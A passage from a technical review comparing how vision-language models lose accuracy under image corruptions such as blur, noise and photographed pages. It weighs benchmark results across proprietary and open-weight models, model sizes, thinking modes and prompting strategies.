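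| GPT-5.1 with a transcript | Documents and scene text | 52.9% | 0.902 | 0.753 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking with the image | Documents and scene text | 79.1% | 0.998 | 0.932 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking with a transcript | Documents and scene text | 65.2% | 0.938 | 0.796 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking with the image | Charts, tables and geometry | 69.7% | 0.977 | 0.870 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Thinking with a transcript | Charts, tables and geometry | 48.8% | 0.910 | 0.665 |

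The transcript lowers both clean accuracy and retention in all three comparisons. Only GPT-5.1 on charts, tables and geometry has higher retention with a transcript, and its clean accuracy there is very low.

This is probably because the language model can't correct a transcription error. If the transcriber writes 3 instead of 8, the language model has no image to check. It also lacks the layout, which might show that the number belongs to another column. A multimodal model that receives the image can use the height of a bar to help read an unclear digit beside it.

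*Towards Signboard-Oriented Visual Question Answering* (2025) gives related evidence from questions about signs. It divides the questions into five groups by how much of the correct answer a text-reading program found in the image. In all four models tested, accuracy depended strongly on this share. Signs that are hard for the program to read may also be hard for other reasons, so the result doesn't prove that reading errors caused the wrong answers.

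OCR-Robust tested only one transcriber, and a better one might close much of the gap for documents.

### Combined corruptions and photographed pages

A phone photograph of a page may be blurred, tilted and badly lit at once. In a small pilot, Cheng and colleagues applied pairs of corruptions at medium severity to the documents and scene text, and tested GPT-5.1. They compared the drop under each pair with the sum of the drops under the two corruptions alone:

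ratio = drop under both corruptions / sum of the two separate drops

A ratio of 1 means that the losses are additive. The published ratios imply that GPT-5.1's separate drops were about 4.6 points for shifted colour channels, 3.9 for snow, 2.7 for pixelation and zero for elastic distortion. The implied drop for glass blur is also zero, although it was the most harmful corruption that the team kept after the first pilot.

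| Pair | Drop | Sum of separate drops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation and snow | 12.7 | 6.6 | 1.91 |
| Colour shift and snow | 9.2 | 8.5 | 1.08 |
| Colour shift and pixelation | 6.2 | 7.2 | 0.86 |
| Elastic distortion and snow | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.47 |
| Elastic distortion and pixelation | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.69 |

Of the ten pairs of corruptions, only pixelation with snow clearly does more harm than the sum of its separate effects, with an extra loss of about 29 of the 482 questions. The other nine pairs differ from the sum by nine questions or fewer, so ratios such as 1.47 and 0.69 may be due to chance. Pixelation merges nearby pixels, so it may smear each snowflake over the surrounding letters and turn a small gap into an unreadable word.

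Adding a third corruption didn't always lower accuracy further. Colour shift and snow together lowered it to 52.4%, but with glass blur added it was 53.7%. The difference is only six or seven questions, too few to suggest that blur helped.

Real photographs cause much larger losses than OCR-Robust's single corruptions. For *WildDoc*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) printed pages from three existing question sets and photographed each page four times, varying the lighting, angle, surroundings and creases in the paper. The table averages their results for 20 models.

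| Content | Score on original images | Score on photographs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 81.3 | 55.5 | 68% |
| Charts | 71.7 | 39.5 | 55% |
| Tables | 61.1 | 39.9 | 65% |

Most of the necessary information was still in the photographs. In a check of 1,000 document questions, people scored 98.1% on the original scans and 97.2% on the photographs. The accuracy of lines transcribed by PaddleOCR, a text-reading program, fell more, by 20.2%.

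These results support the finding that charts are especially fragile, but tables do almost as well as documents. This comparison is uncertain because the document score gives partial credit for similar text. If the answer is 1,250 and a model writes 1,950, four of the five characters match, so the model earns most of the credit. The loss on documents would probably look larger under exact matching.

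Average accuracy also overstates how reliably a model can read a given page. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 66.5% of questions about photographed charts correctly on average, but it answered only 45.5% of the questions correctly in all four photographs of the same chart. Someone who photographs a chart twice may therefore get different answers to the same question.

### Text questions and scene questions

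In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 5,000 questions about text in images (TextVQA) and 12,578 questions about objects and scenes (GQA). They applied 19 corruptions at five severities. Accuracy on clean images was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. The table shows results at the highest severity, most of them approximate.

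| Corruption | TextVQA accuracy | GQA accuracy | TextVQA retention | GQA retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 45% | 45% | 78% | 72% |
| Zoom blur | 45% | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Elastic distortion | 51.6% | 49.3% | 90% | 79% |
| Contrast | 51.6% | 52.7% | 90% | 84% |
| Motion blur | 51–52% | 53% | 90% | 85% |
| Impulse noise | 53% | 50% | 92% | 80% |
| Frost | 53% | 53% | 92% | 85% |
| Speckle noise | 54% | 54% | 94% | 86% |

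The model keeps a larger share of its accuracy on text for every corruption in the table except zoom blur. Usama and colleagues nonetheless emphasise how badly text recognition suffers under blur and snow. They also contradict themselves about glass blur, describing it in one place as the mildest blur for TextVQA, with 56% accuracy at the highest severity, and in another as among the most damaging corruptions for the same questions.

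The apparent robustness on text may come from a separate program that reads the text in each image and adds it to the prompt. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5's published TextVQA score relied on such a program, and *Cobra* (2024) describes this kind of prompt as LLaVA's default. With the added text, the model scores 59.8% in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, whereas *OCRBench* reports 38.7% for the 7B version. Differences in scoring may explain part of that gap, but Usama and colleagues report 57.5%, which is much closer to the score with the added text.

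If their test used the default prompt and the program had read the clean images, the correct text stayed in the prompt however badly the image was corrupted. The measured loss on TextVQA would then be much too small. Having the correct text in the prompt might also explain why LLaVA-1.5 lost only 3 points on TextVQA in the experiment by Xing and colleagues, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 14.

LLaVA-1.5 is also a poor model for testing how corruption affects small print. It resizes images to 336 pixels across, so a letter 12 pixels high in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 4 pixels before it reaches the encoder. Without help, the model would fail on much of the small text even in clean images. The questions it could still answer would mostly involve large lettering, which survives corruption better.

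## Proprietary against open-weight models

Proprietary models usually answer more questions correctly on corrupted images than open-weight models, but this can simply reflect their higher accuracy on clean images. The fairest comparisons, between models with similar clean accuracy, give mixed results. In one experiment, Gemini-3-Flash clearly lost less than its open-weight rivals, while in another, GPT-4o lost about twice as much as an open-weight model with the same clean accuracy.

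### R-Bench in 2024

R-Bench, by Li and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and 16 open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. It used 1,485 questions, divided equally among multiple choice, short answers and captions. The images came from seven existing datasets and a camera mounted on a robot. The table shows the six models that scored best on corrupted images, out of a maximum of 1. Each cell gives the scores at low, middle and high corruption strength.

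| Model | Type | Multiple choice | Short answers | Captions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0.82, 0.77, 0.74 | 0.72, 0.73, 0.69 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Proprietary | 0.71, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.71, 0.70, 0.68 | 0.37, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.572 |
| Gemini Pro | Proprietary | 0.75, 0.70, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.58 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.37 | 0.571 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Open-weight | 0.72, 0.68, 0.62 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.62 | 0.42, 0.40, 0.37 | 0.564 |
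| InternVL2 | Open-weight | 0.71, 0.70, 0.63 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.38, 0.37, 0.34 | 0.561 |
| Gemini Flash | Proprietary | 0.72, 0.67, 0.71 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.550 |

On R-Bench, GPT-4o is 6 points ahead of the other five models, which are within about 2 points of each other. Two small open-weight models score higher than Gemini Flash, so the results show a lead for GPT-4o more than for proprietary models in general.

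A GPT model graded the captions and short answers, which may have favoured GPT-4o's phrasing. Such a bias can't explain much of GPT-4o's lead on multiple choice, where the grader was needed only if a model didn't answer with a plain option letter.

These scores don't show whether GPT-4o is more robust, because the results tables leave out clean accuracy. Comparing scores under the weakest and strongest corruption is a rough substitute. All six models keep between 91% and 95% of their average score, and the two open-weight models (91% and 93%) are no different from the proprietary ones. On this evidence, GPT-4o is more accurate but not clearly more robust. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues suggest that makers of proprietary models work on getting them to give the same answer for clean and corrupted images, and that open-weight developers first improve accuracy on clean ones.

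The effect of severity is uncertain, though, because each question seems to appear at only one strength, so the three levels contain different questions. For most models, the multiple-choice scores are consistent with 170 questions at low strength, 161 at middle and 164 at high. GPT-4o's middle score is consistent only with 164 questions and its high score only with 161, so the table probably swaps the two scores. If so, GPT-4o did better under the strongest corruption than under the middle one.

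### The human baseline

Li and colleagues also had five people answer the questions. The participants first saw examples of all 33 corruptions, and the team excluded anyone who couldn't make sense of the distorted images. It then dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the rest.

| Corrupted images | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.735 | 0.909 |
| Short answers | 0.712 | 0.678 |
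| Captions | 0.414 | 0.425 |
| Low strength | 0.644 | 0.671 |
| Middle strength | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| High strength | 0.604 | 0.672 |
| Bad light, obstacles and camera shake | 0.533 | 0.629 |

People do equally well at every corruption strength, while GPT-4o loses 4 points between the lowest and the highest. The human result is surprising because R-Bench defines high strength as damage severe enough to mislead people. Perhaps the participants were harder to mislead because of their training.

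If corruption barely affects people, their overall average of about 0.67 must mostly reflect how R-Bench scores answers. A caption of about 40 words can be accurate and still leave out points in the reference caption. GPT-4o even scores higher than people on short answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to open-ended questions that different people answer differently.

Multiple choice is therefore the most informative comparison, but GPT-4o has two different scores for it, 0.735 in the comparison with people and an average of 0.777 in the main results. GPT-4o is 17 or 13 points behind people, depending on which figure is right.

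### Matched models in 2025

The reduced version of MLLM-IC, from *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, includes clean accuracy, so it allows a direct test. Two of its 11 models are proprietary. The table compares these two with four of the open-weight models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points | Retention | Accuracy under blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
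| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 73.2% | 6.5 | 92% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 71.9% | 6.8 | 91% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 | 92% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 62.2% | 8.3 | 88% | 53.6% |
| TransCore-M | 70.2% | 66.3% | 3.9 | 94% | 62.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 3.9 | 94% | 58.1% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B score within a point of each other on clean images and lose almost the same amount when images are corrupted. GPT-4o and TransCore-M have the same clean accuracy, but GPT-4o loses more than twice as much, so a floor effect can't explain the difference. GPT-4o also has the lowest retention of all 11 models.

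GPT-4o's low score in MLLM-IC may have more to do with the test than with the model. On R-Bench's multiple-choice questions about corrupted images, GPT-4o beats LLaVA-1.5 by an average of 31 points, but in MLLM-IC it is half a point behind. It trails mainly on questions about objects and their parts, scoring 57.8% to LLaVA-1.5's 67.6%, and leads by 17 points on questions that need outside knowledge. The two benchmarks use different questions, but such a large reversal suggests that something lowered GPT-4o's score. For example, it may have declined to answer questions about unclear images, or answered in a format that the scoring didn't recognise.

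Proprietary models had no consistent advantage on the blurred chess scenes from Arnould and colleagues either. When blur increased from medium to high, GPT-4.1 kept a larger share of its counting accuracy than Llama-4-Scout but a smaller share than Llama-4-Maverick, both of which are open-weight.

### Gemini and GPT in OCR-Robust

Cheng and colleagues tested reasoning over text, charts and tables, and conclude that proprietary models lead in overall robustness. The three proprietary models they tested were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, and they ran Gemini-3-Flash both with and without thinking mode. In the table, "charts" includes tables and geometry diagrams, and the last row is the average of the 12 open-weight models.

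| Model | Average retention, documents | Average retention, charts | Worst-case retention, documents | Worst-case retention, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.986 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.911 | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.717 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.961 | 0.892 | 0.875 | 0.624 |
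| Open-weight average | 0.934 | 0.899 | 0.818 | 0.638 |

Gemini-3-Flash has a clear lead in robustness that its accuracy on clean images doesn't explain. On documents and scene text, its clean accuracy is only one point above Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's (80.7% against 79.7%), but it retains more of that accuracy under corruption, both on average and in the worst case. On charts, its clean accuracy is almost 7 points lower than Qwen's, yet under its most harmful corruption it answers about 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for Qwen.

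GPT-5.2 doesn't share this advantage. Its average retention is third from last among the 18 systems on both sets of questions, and its worst-case retention is below that of the open-weight InternVL3.5-14B. That last difference amounts to only about 14 questions on documents and 5 on charts, so InternVL isn't necessarily more robust. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash have nearly the same clean accuracy on charts (71.8% and 71.5%), but at their worst they are 10 points apart. This gap between the two proprietary models is much larger than the one between GPT-5.2 and the best open-weight model.

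GPT-5.1 has higher worst-case retention than every open-weight model on both sets, but its margins over the best of them are only 0.007 and 0.024. On charts, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct has the same clean accuracy as GPT-5.1 (49.7%) but a worst-case retention of only 0.555. This is some evidence of a proprietary advantage beyond the Gemini family, but three models from two companies are too few to support a claim about proprietary models as a class, especially when one of the three has below-average retention.

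The way the questions were written may also have helped the proprietary models. For 312 of the 482 questions about documents and scene text, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the question and supplied the answer, which people then checked. Models from the same families may find such questions easier. This could raise their clean accuracy on documents, but it can't explain Gemini's lead on charts, because those questions came from existing datasets.

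*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six open-weight models describe scientific figures. GPT-5.2 scored 88.9 under one kind of selective blur and 81.7 under another. The paper links the gap to whether the surrounding context can supply the missing information. A model that infers hidden values well may therefore appear to read blurred figures better than it does.

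### GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7

The ICML 2026 version of VLM-RobustBench (Saxena et al.) includes GPT-5.4-mini, but its abstract gives no separate score for that model. The largest drop in the abstract is about 34 points, the same as in the March version. If that figure covers all 15 models, GPT-5.4-mini's largest drop was no greater than that of the worst-affected open-weight model, which is a very loose limit. According to the summary for general readers, the same weaknesses appear across model families, including in very large models.

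BRUCE, the chemistry and mathematics benchmark by Rehman and Shafique, tests Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The table shows its results on chemistry questions from ScienceQA.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | Open-weight | 85.1% | 84.0% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open-weight | 87.2% | 84.2% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 85.1% | 80.3% | 94% |
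| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Proprietary | 58.0% | 53.5% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 74% |

Both open-weight models in the table keep more of their accuracy than all three proprietary ones, which would reverse the finding from OCR-Robust. But the Claude results look like a fault in the experiment. On a second set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scores exactly 0% on clean images and 13.6% when parts of the images are missing. On the ScienceQA questions, it also scores 10 points higher with parts of the images missing than with whole images. Rehman and Shafique argue against an implementation error, partly because repeated runs gave the same zero. But those runs used the same prompts and the same answer-extraction program, so a fault in either would have produced zero every time.

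Gemini 3.5 Flash may have answered a different sample of ScienceQA questions from the other models. Most of the other models' scores fit a set of 94 questions, but no number of correct answers out of 94 gives Gemini's 58.0%. That score would fit a set of 50 or 100 questions.

GPT-4.1 shows none of these problems. It is as accurate as InternVL2.5-8B on clean images but loses about 5 points under an average corruption, compared with 1 for InternVL. With 94 questions, that gap is three or four answers, too few to rank the two models.

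### The newest models

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) compared 27 open-weight models with six proprietary ones: the older GPT-5-mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tasks included reading text, finding small objects, recognising attributes and reading values from charts. Kim and Moon applied blur, JPEG compression, occlusion and noise at five levels each, and separately shrank the images in steps to 1/32 of their original width and height.

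GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score about 20 points higher than the open-weight models at full resolution, but all of them score about the same at the smallest size. This larger drop doesn't show that the proprietary models are less robust. The last step shrinks a photograph 1,000 pixels wide to about 31 pixels, which leaves even an excellent model almost no detail to use. Kim and Moon also count a question as wrong if the image is smaller than the model accepts.

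Judging by the intermediate sizes, the lead of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 over the open-weight models probably shrinks steadily as images lose detail. Averaged over the five reduced sizes and the four tasks, their drops differ from the open-weight average by 13.5 and 12.1 points. The difference would average about 12 points if their 20-point lead shrank evenly, but only about 4 if it lasted until the final step. The same pattern could appear if every model kept the same fraction of its score, since stronger models have more points to lose. The estimate is also rough, because a typical open-weight model's drop differs from the average by 6.4 points.

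The study tests whether models can predict their own weaknesses, so its results mostly describe how accurate those predictions are. But Kim and Moon are releasing every model's answers, which other researchers could use to calculate how much performance each model retains under blur, compression, occlusion and noise. That would be the first broad comparison of current proprietary models with open-weight ones.

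None of the experiments described here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Researchers often test cheaper models such as Gemini Flash or GPT-5.4-mini, probably because testing a full set of corruptions requires so many answers. Cheng and colleagues say their budget limited how many proprietary models they could test. Results for "proprietary models" may therefore be weak evidence about the most expensive ones.

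There are also few results for recent open-weight models. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports MMMU-Pro results for GLM-5.3 with an added vision component. The model scored 62.9% on clean images, and light noise changed this by less than 2 points. On a smaller sample, heavy noise lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 51.7%. Models can answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the image, so these results are weak evidence that GLM-5.3 interprets noisy images well.

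### Hidden image processing and unknown size

A proprietary service may resize or recompress an image before the model processes it, and outside researchers usually can't check whether it has. These changes can make a model look more or less robust than it is. In Kim and Moon's experiment, images had to be shrunk if they exceeded 1.2 megapixels for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or 16.9 for the other four proprietary models.

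Suppose a test starts with an 8K photograph of about 33 megapixels. Halving its width and height leaves 8.3 megapixels, and halving them again leaves 2.1. All three versions exceed Claude Haiku 5.5's limit, so it receives nearly the same 1.2-megapixel image each time. Its accuracy would barely change across the three versions, but only because even the original loses most of its detail before the model receives it. A model that accepts 16.9 megapixels would start with more detail, so its accuracy could fall further.

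Open-weight models also resize images, but researchers can see how. In BRUCE, InternVL2.5-8B received images of 448 × 448 pixels. The strongest blur in BRUCE had a radius of 4 pixels, which would shrink to about 1.3 pixels before reaching the encoder if the original image was 1,344 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 reduces images even further, which may help explain its high retention in MLLM-IC, because resizing already removes fine detail that blur would otherwise remove.

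Researchers also don't know how large the proprietary models are. R-Bench compared them with open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters, and the open-weight models in Kim and Moon's study have 2 to 31 billion. If a proprietary model does better, its size, training data or image processing could explain why, and none of these depends on whether its parameters are public. A fairer experiment would first shrink every image to a size that all the models accept unchanged and then corrupt it. It would also need open-weight models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

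## Size, thinking mode and model family

A larger model usually answers more questions correctly on corrupted images than a smaller one from the same family, but it doesn't reliably lose less accuracy. On everyday images, the family matters more than the size. Comparing models within a family is the fairest test of size, because their training is probably the most similar.

### Size on everyday images

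Saxena and colleagues tested two or three sizes each of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, and one size of Gemma 3. The table shows their MMBench results over 133 corrupted settings. A severe failure is a drop in accuracy of more than a tenth of its clean value. The average drop is the model's mean relative corruption error multiplied by its visual gain.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop in points | Severe failures | Mean corruption error |
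|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 5 (3.8%) | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 7 (5.3%) | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 5 (3.8%) | 62.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 13 (9.8%) | 98.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 11 (8.3%) | 81.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 12 (9.0%) | 92.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 6 (4.5%) | 79.2% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 6 (4.5%) | 78.2% |
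| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 11 (8.3%) | 100% |

Within each family, the number of settings with severe failures varies by at most two and shows no trend with model size. The differences between families are much larger. Qwen3-VL-4B fails severely in fewer than half as many settings as InternVL3.5-14B, which is more than three times its size.

The average drop is slightly smaller in larger models. In InternVL3.5, it is 0.8 points smaller for the 14B version than for the 4B version, a difference of about seven of the 869 questions. Saxena and colleagues fitted a line to each family and found that ten times as many parameters would reduce the drop by 1.4 points in InternVL3.5, 1.0 in Molmo2 and 0.4 in Qwen3-VL. But they had only two or three models to fit each line.

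On MMMU-Pro, the fitted drop again shrinks with model size for InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. For Qwen3-VL, however, it grows with size by about 3 points, probably because the 4B model barely uses the images in those questions.

Mean corruption error favours the large Qwen models much more strongly, but it mostly reflects clean accuracy. In InternVL3.5, it ranks the 8B model ahead of the 14B model, although the 14B model loses less accuracy to corruption.

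Comparing the Qwen models by size is also complicated, because Qwen3-VL-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. By that count, it is the smallest of the three. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 are easier to compare, and in the experiment by Ishmam and colleagues, the 13B version lost slightly more of its clean accuracy.

### Size on documents and charts

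OCR-Robust covers a wider range of model sizes. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results for the versions without built-in thinking. "Charts" again includes tables and geometry diagrams. The last column is clean accuracy on charts multiplied by worst-case retention.

| Model | Worst-case retention, documents | Clean accuracy, charts | Worst-case retention, charts | Lowest accuracy, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
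| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.796 | 51.5% | 0.647 | 33% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.835 | 56.7% | 0.631 | 36% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.838 | 55.5% | 0.738 | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.794 | 61.5% | 0.650 | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.788 | 49.7% | 0.555 | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.770 | 49.4% | 0.632 | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.826 | 57.3% | 0.640 | 37% |

InternVL3.5-14B has the best worst-case retention in its family on both charts and documents, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that scaling alone doesn't guarantee robustness. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 14B model's advantage over the 38B model is smaller than it looks from retention alone. When each model faces its most harmful corruption, the 14B model answers about 135 of the 330 chart questions correctly and the 38B model about 132. The 38B model has lower retention because it answers 20 more questions correctly on clean images. On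 documents, it still answers about 15 more questions correctly than the 14B model in the worst case, and on charts it has the higher average retention (0.941 against 0.912).

Chance could also explain much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues resampled the questions to estimate uncertainty for ten systems, but the 14B model was not one of them. On charts, the 95% interval for the 38B model's worst-case retention runs from 0.56 to 0.73. If the 14B model's interval is as wide, the two overlap considerably.

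In Qwen3-VL, worst-case retention on charts rises from 0.555 at 4B to 0.640 at 32B, but the intervals overlap. The 32B model's clearest advantage is its higher accuracy. Even in the worst case, it answers about 60% of the document questions correctly, compared with 54% for the 8B model on clean images.

### Very small and compressed models

Phones and robots often lack the memory for a large model. Developers can use a very small model instead, or compress a larger one by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares SmolVLM2-500M, which has about half a billion parameters, with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B quantised from 16 bits per parameter to 4, which cuts its memory use from about 16 gigabytes to 4.5.

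Erol applied mild Gaussian blur, roughly the second of the five levels in ImageNet-C, to 100 images on which both models had been correct. Erol later ran two more Qwen models on the same images.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Correct on clean images | Correct on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M | 16 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 81 | 77 |

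SmolVLM2-500M and the 4-bit Qwen model each lose 3 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7. They failed on different images, three each. A test of 100 images could easily miss a difference of several points, so the equal losses don't show that the two models are equally robust.

The 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen both got 97 of the blurred images right. The 4-bit version started at 100 only because Erol chose images it had already answered correctly, without requiring the same of the 16-bit version. This selection could explain why the 4-bit version lost 3 points and the 16-bit version lost none, a difference Erol suggests is due to quantisation making Qwen more sensitive to blur. The 3B model's loss of four answers is also too small to show that size protects against blur.

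The test was probably too easy to separate the models. Its VQAv2 questions came from the 38% that both original models answered correctly, which favours simple images. Some of the other candidates were captions, and Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared at least one content word with the reference, so blur could make a caption much worse without changing its score. A better test of compression would run the same model at 4 and 16 bits on thousands of unselected images, with stronger corruption.

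### Thinking mode

Thinking models might work around a damaged image by checking several clues, or they might reason at length from one misread detail. Saxena and colleagues compared the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL with ordinary versions that had to reply with a single letter. The table shows the results on MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop in points | Largest drop in points | Lowest accuracy |
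|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, single letter | 31.5% | −0.5 | 7.4 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 43.5% | 2.5 | 19.1 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, single letter | 35.2% | 0.5 | 9.0 | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 50.0% | 3.8 | 23.1 | 27% |

Thinking raises accuracy in the two model pairs by 12 and 15 points on clean images, and by 9 and 12 points on corrupted images overall. But under the most harmful corruption, the thinking models do no better than the ordinary ones, and all four score close to the 24% that the ordinary models get with no image at all. Reasoning probably can't help once the image no longer contains the evidence needed to answer.

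The thinking models also drop by more than 10 points in 13% of the settings, while the ordinary versions of the same size never do. This is partly because the thinking models have more accuracy to lose. Their results also contain some extra randomness, because Saxena and colleagues used random sampling to generate their answers but always took the most likely next token from the other models.

Thinking makes almost no difference on MMBench, where most questions need little reasoning. It raises clean accuracy by about a point at both sizes, and the average drop under corruption goes from 1.9 to 1.8 points for the 4B model and from 2.5 to 3.0 points for the 8B model.

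In OCR-Robust, thinking improves retention on documents but not clearly on charts. On documents, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B has a worst-case retention of 0.875 and the ordinary version 0.770. On charts, the figures are 0.624 and 0.632. The thinking version still answers more chart questions correctly in the worst case, 49% against 31%. These results differ from the MMMU-Pro result, perhaps because the corruptions in OCR-Robust leave more of the image readable than the strongest corruptions in VLM-RobustBench do.

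Thinking mode doesn't raise clean accuracy in every model. With thinking enabled, Gemini-3-Flash scores nearly 2 points lower on both documents and charts, and its worst-case retention rises by only about 0.01.

### Step-by-step prompts

Users can also ask an ordinary model to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues tested this with three models. In each table cell, the first figure is from the standard prompt and the second is from the step-by-step prompt.

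| Model | Content | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Documents | 49.8%, 79.7% | 0.788, 0.814 | 39%, 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Documents | 54.2%, 79.3% | 0.770, 0.874 | 42%, 69% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Documents | 57.3%, 74.7% | 0.835, 0.861 | 48%, 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Charts | 49.7%, 70.9% | 0.555, 0.624 | 28%, 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Charts | 49.4%, 76.1% | 0.632, 0.594 | 31%, 45% |
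| InternVL3.5-8B | Charts | 56.7%, 61.8% | 0.631, 0.652 | 36%, 40% |

Step-by-step prompts raise the lowest accuracy in all six rows, by 4 to 28 points, so they are the better choice for getting correct answers from poor images, even if retention falls. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these prompts improve accuracy but don't reliably improve worst-case robustness. That is a fair description of retention on charts, which rises in two models and falls in one.

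The gains are so large partly because the standard prompt requires the model to output only the answer. Many of the questions need arithmetic or several facts from the page, so this requirement probably lowers ordinary models' scores even on clean images.

Adding worked examples to the prompt has much less effect. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 zero to three examples, its average retention on documents stayed between 0.916 and 0.941, with no steady trend.

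Step-by-step prompts have a less favourable effect in VLM-RobustBench. With such a prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B's clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro rises from 35.2% to 42.0%, but its average drop under corruption grows from 0.5 to 3.1 points. On MMBench, the same prompt slightly lowers clean accuracy and raises the average drop from 2.5 to 3.2 points.

### How the families differ

The table shows the drops on MMBench, averaged over the models in each family. All the corruptions except glass blur are at high severity.

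| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 7.0 | 6.9 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Solarising | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 26.3 |
| Upsampling | 28.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 30.6 |

The four model families differ most under noise, pixelation and downsampling, which damage fine detail. Qwen3-VL loses about half as much as InternVL3.5 in these cases. Under elastic distortion and upsampling, the two most harmful corruptions, all four lose similar amounts.

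Model size explains little of the difference in losses between models. Under strong pixelation, the 4B, 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3.5 lose between 12.7 and 13.2 points, while the Qwen3-VL models lose about 6 on average. A floor effect can't explain the gap either, because every model scores between 85% and 91% on clean images. The result for the Gemma 3 family is less certain because it comes from a single model.

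Some differences between models are too small to affect the averages much. Under strong JPEG compression, Gemma's answers changed from correct to wrong on 4.3% of all MMBench questions, compared with 0.8% to 2.3% for the other models.

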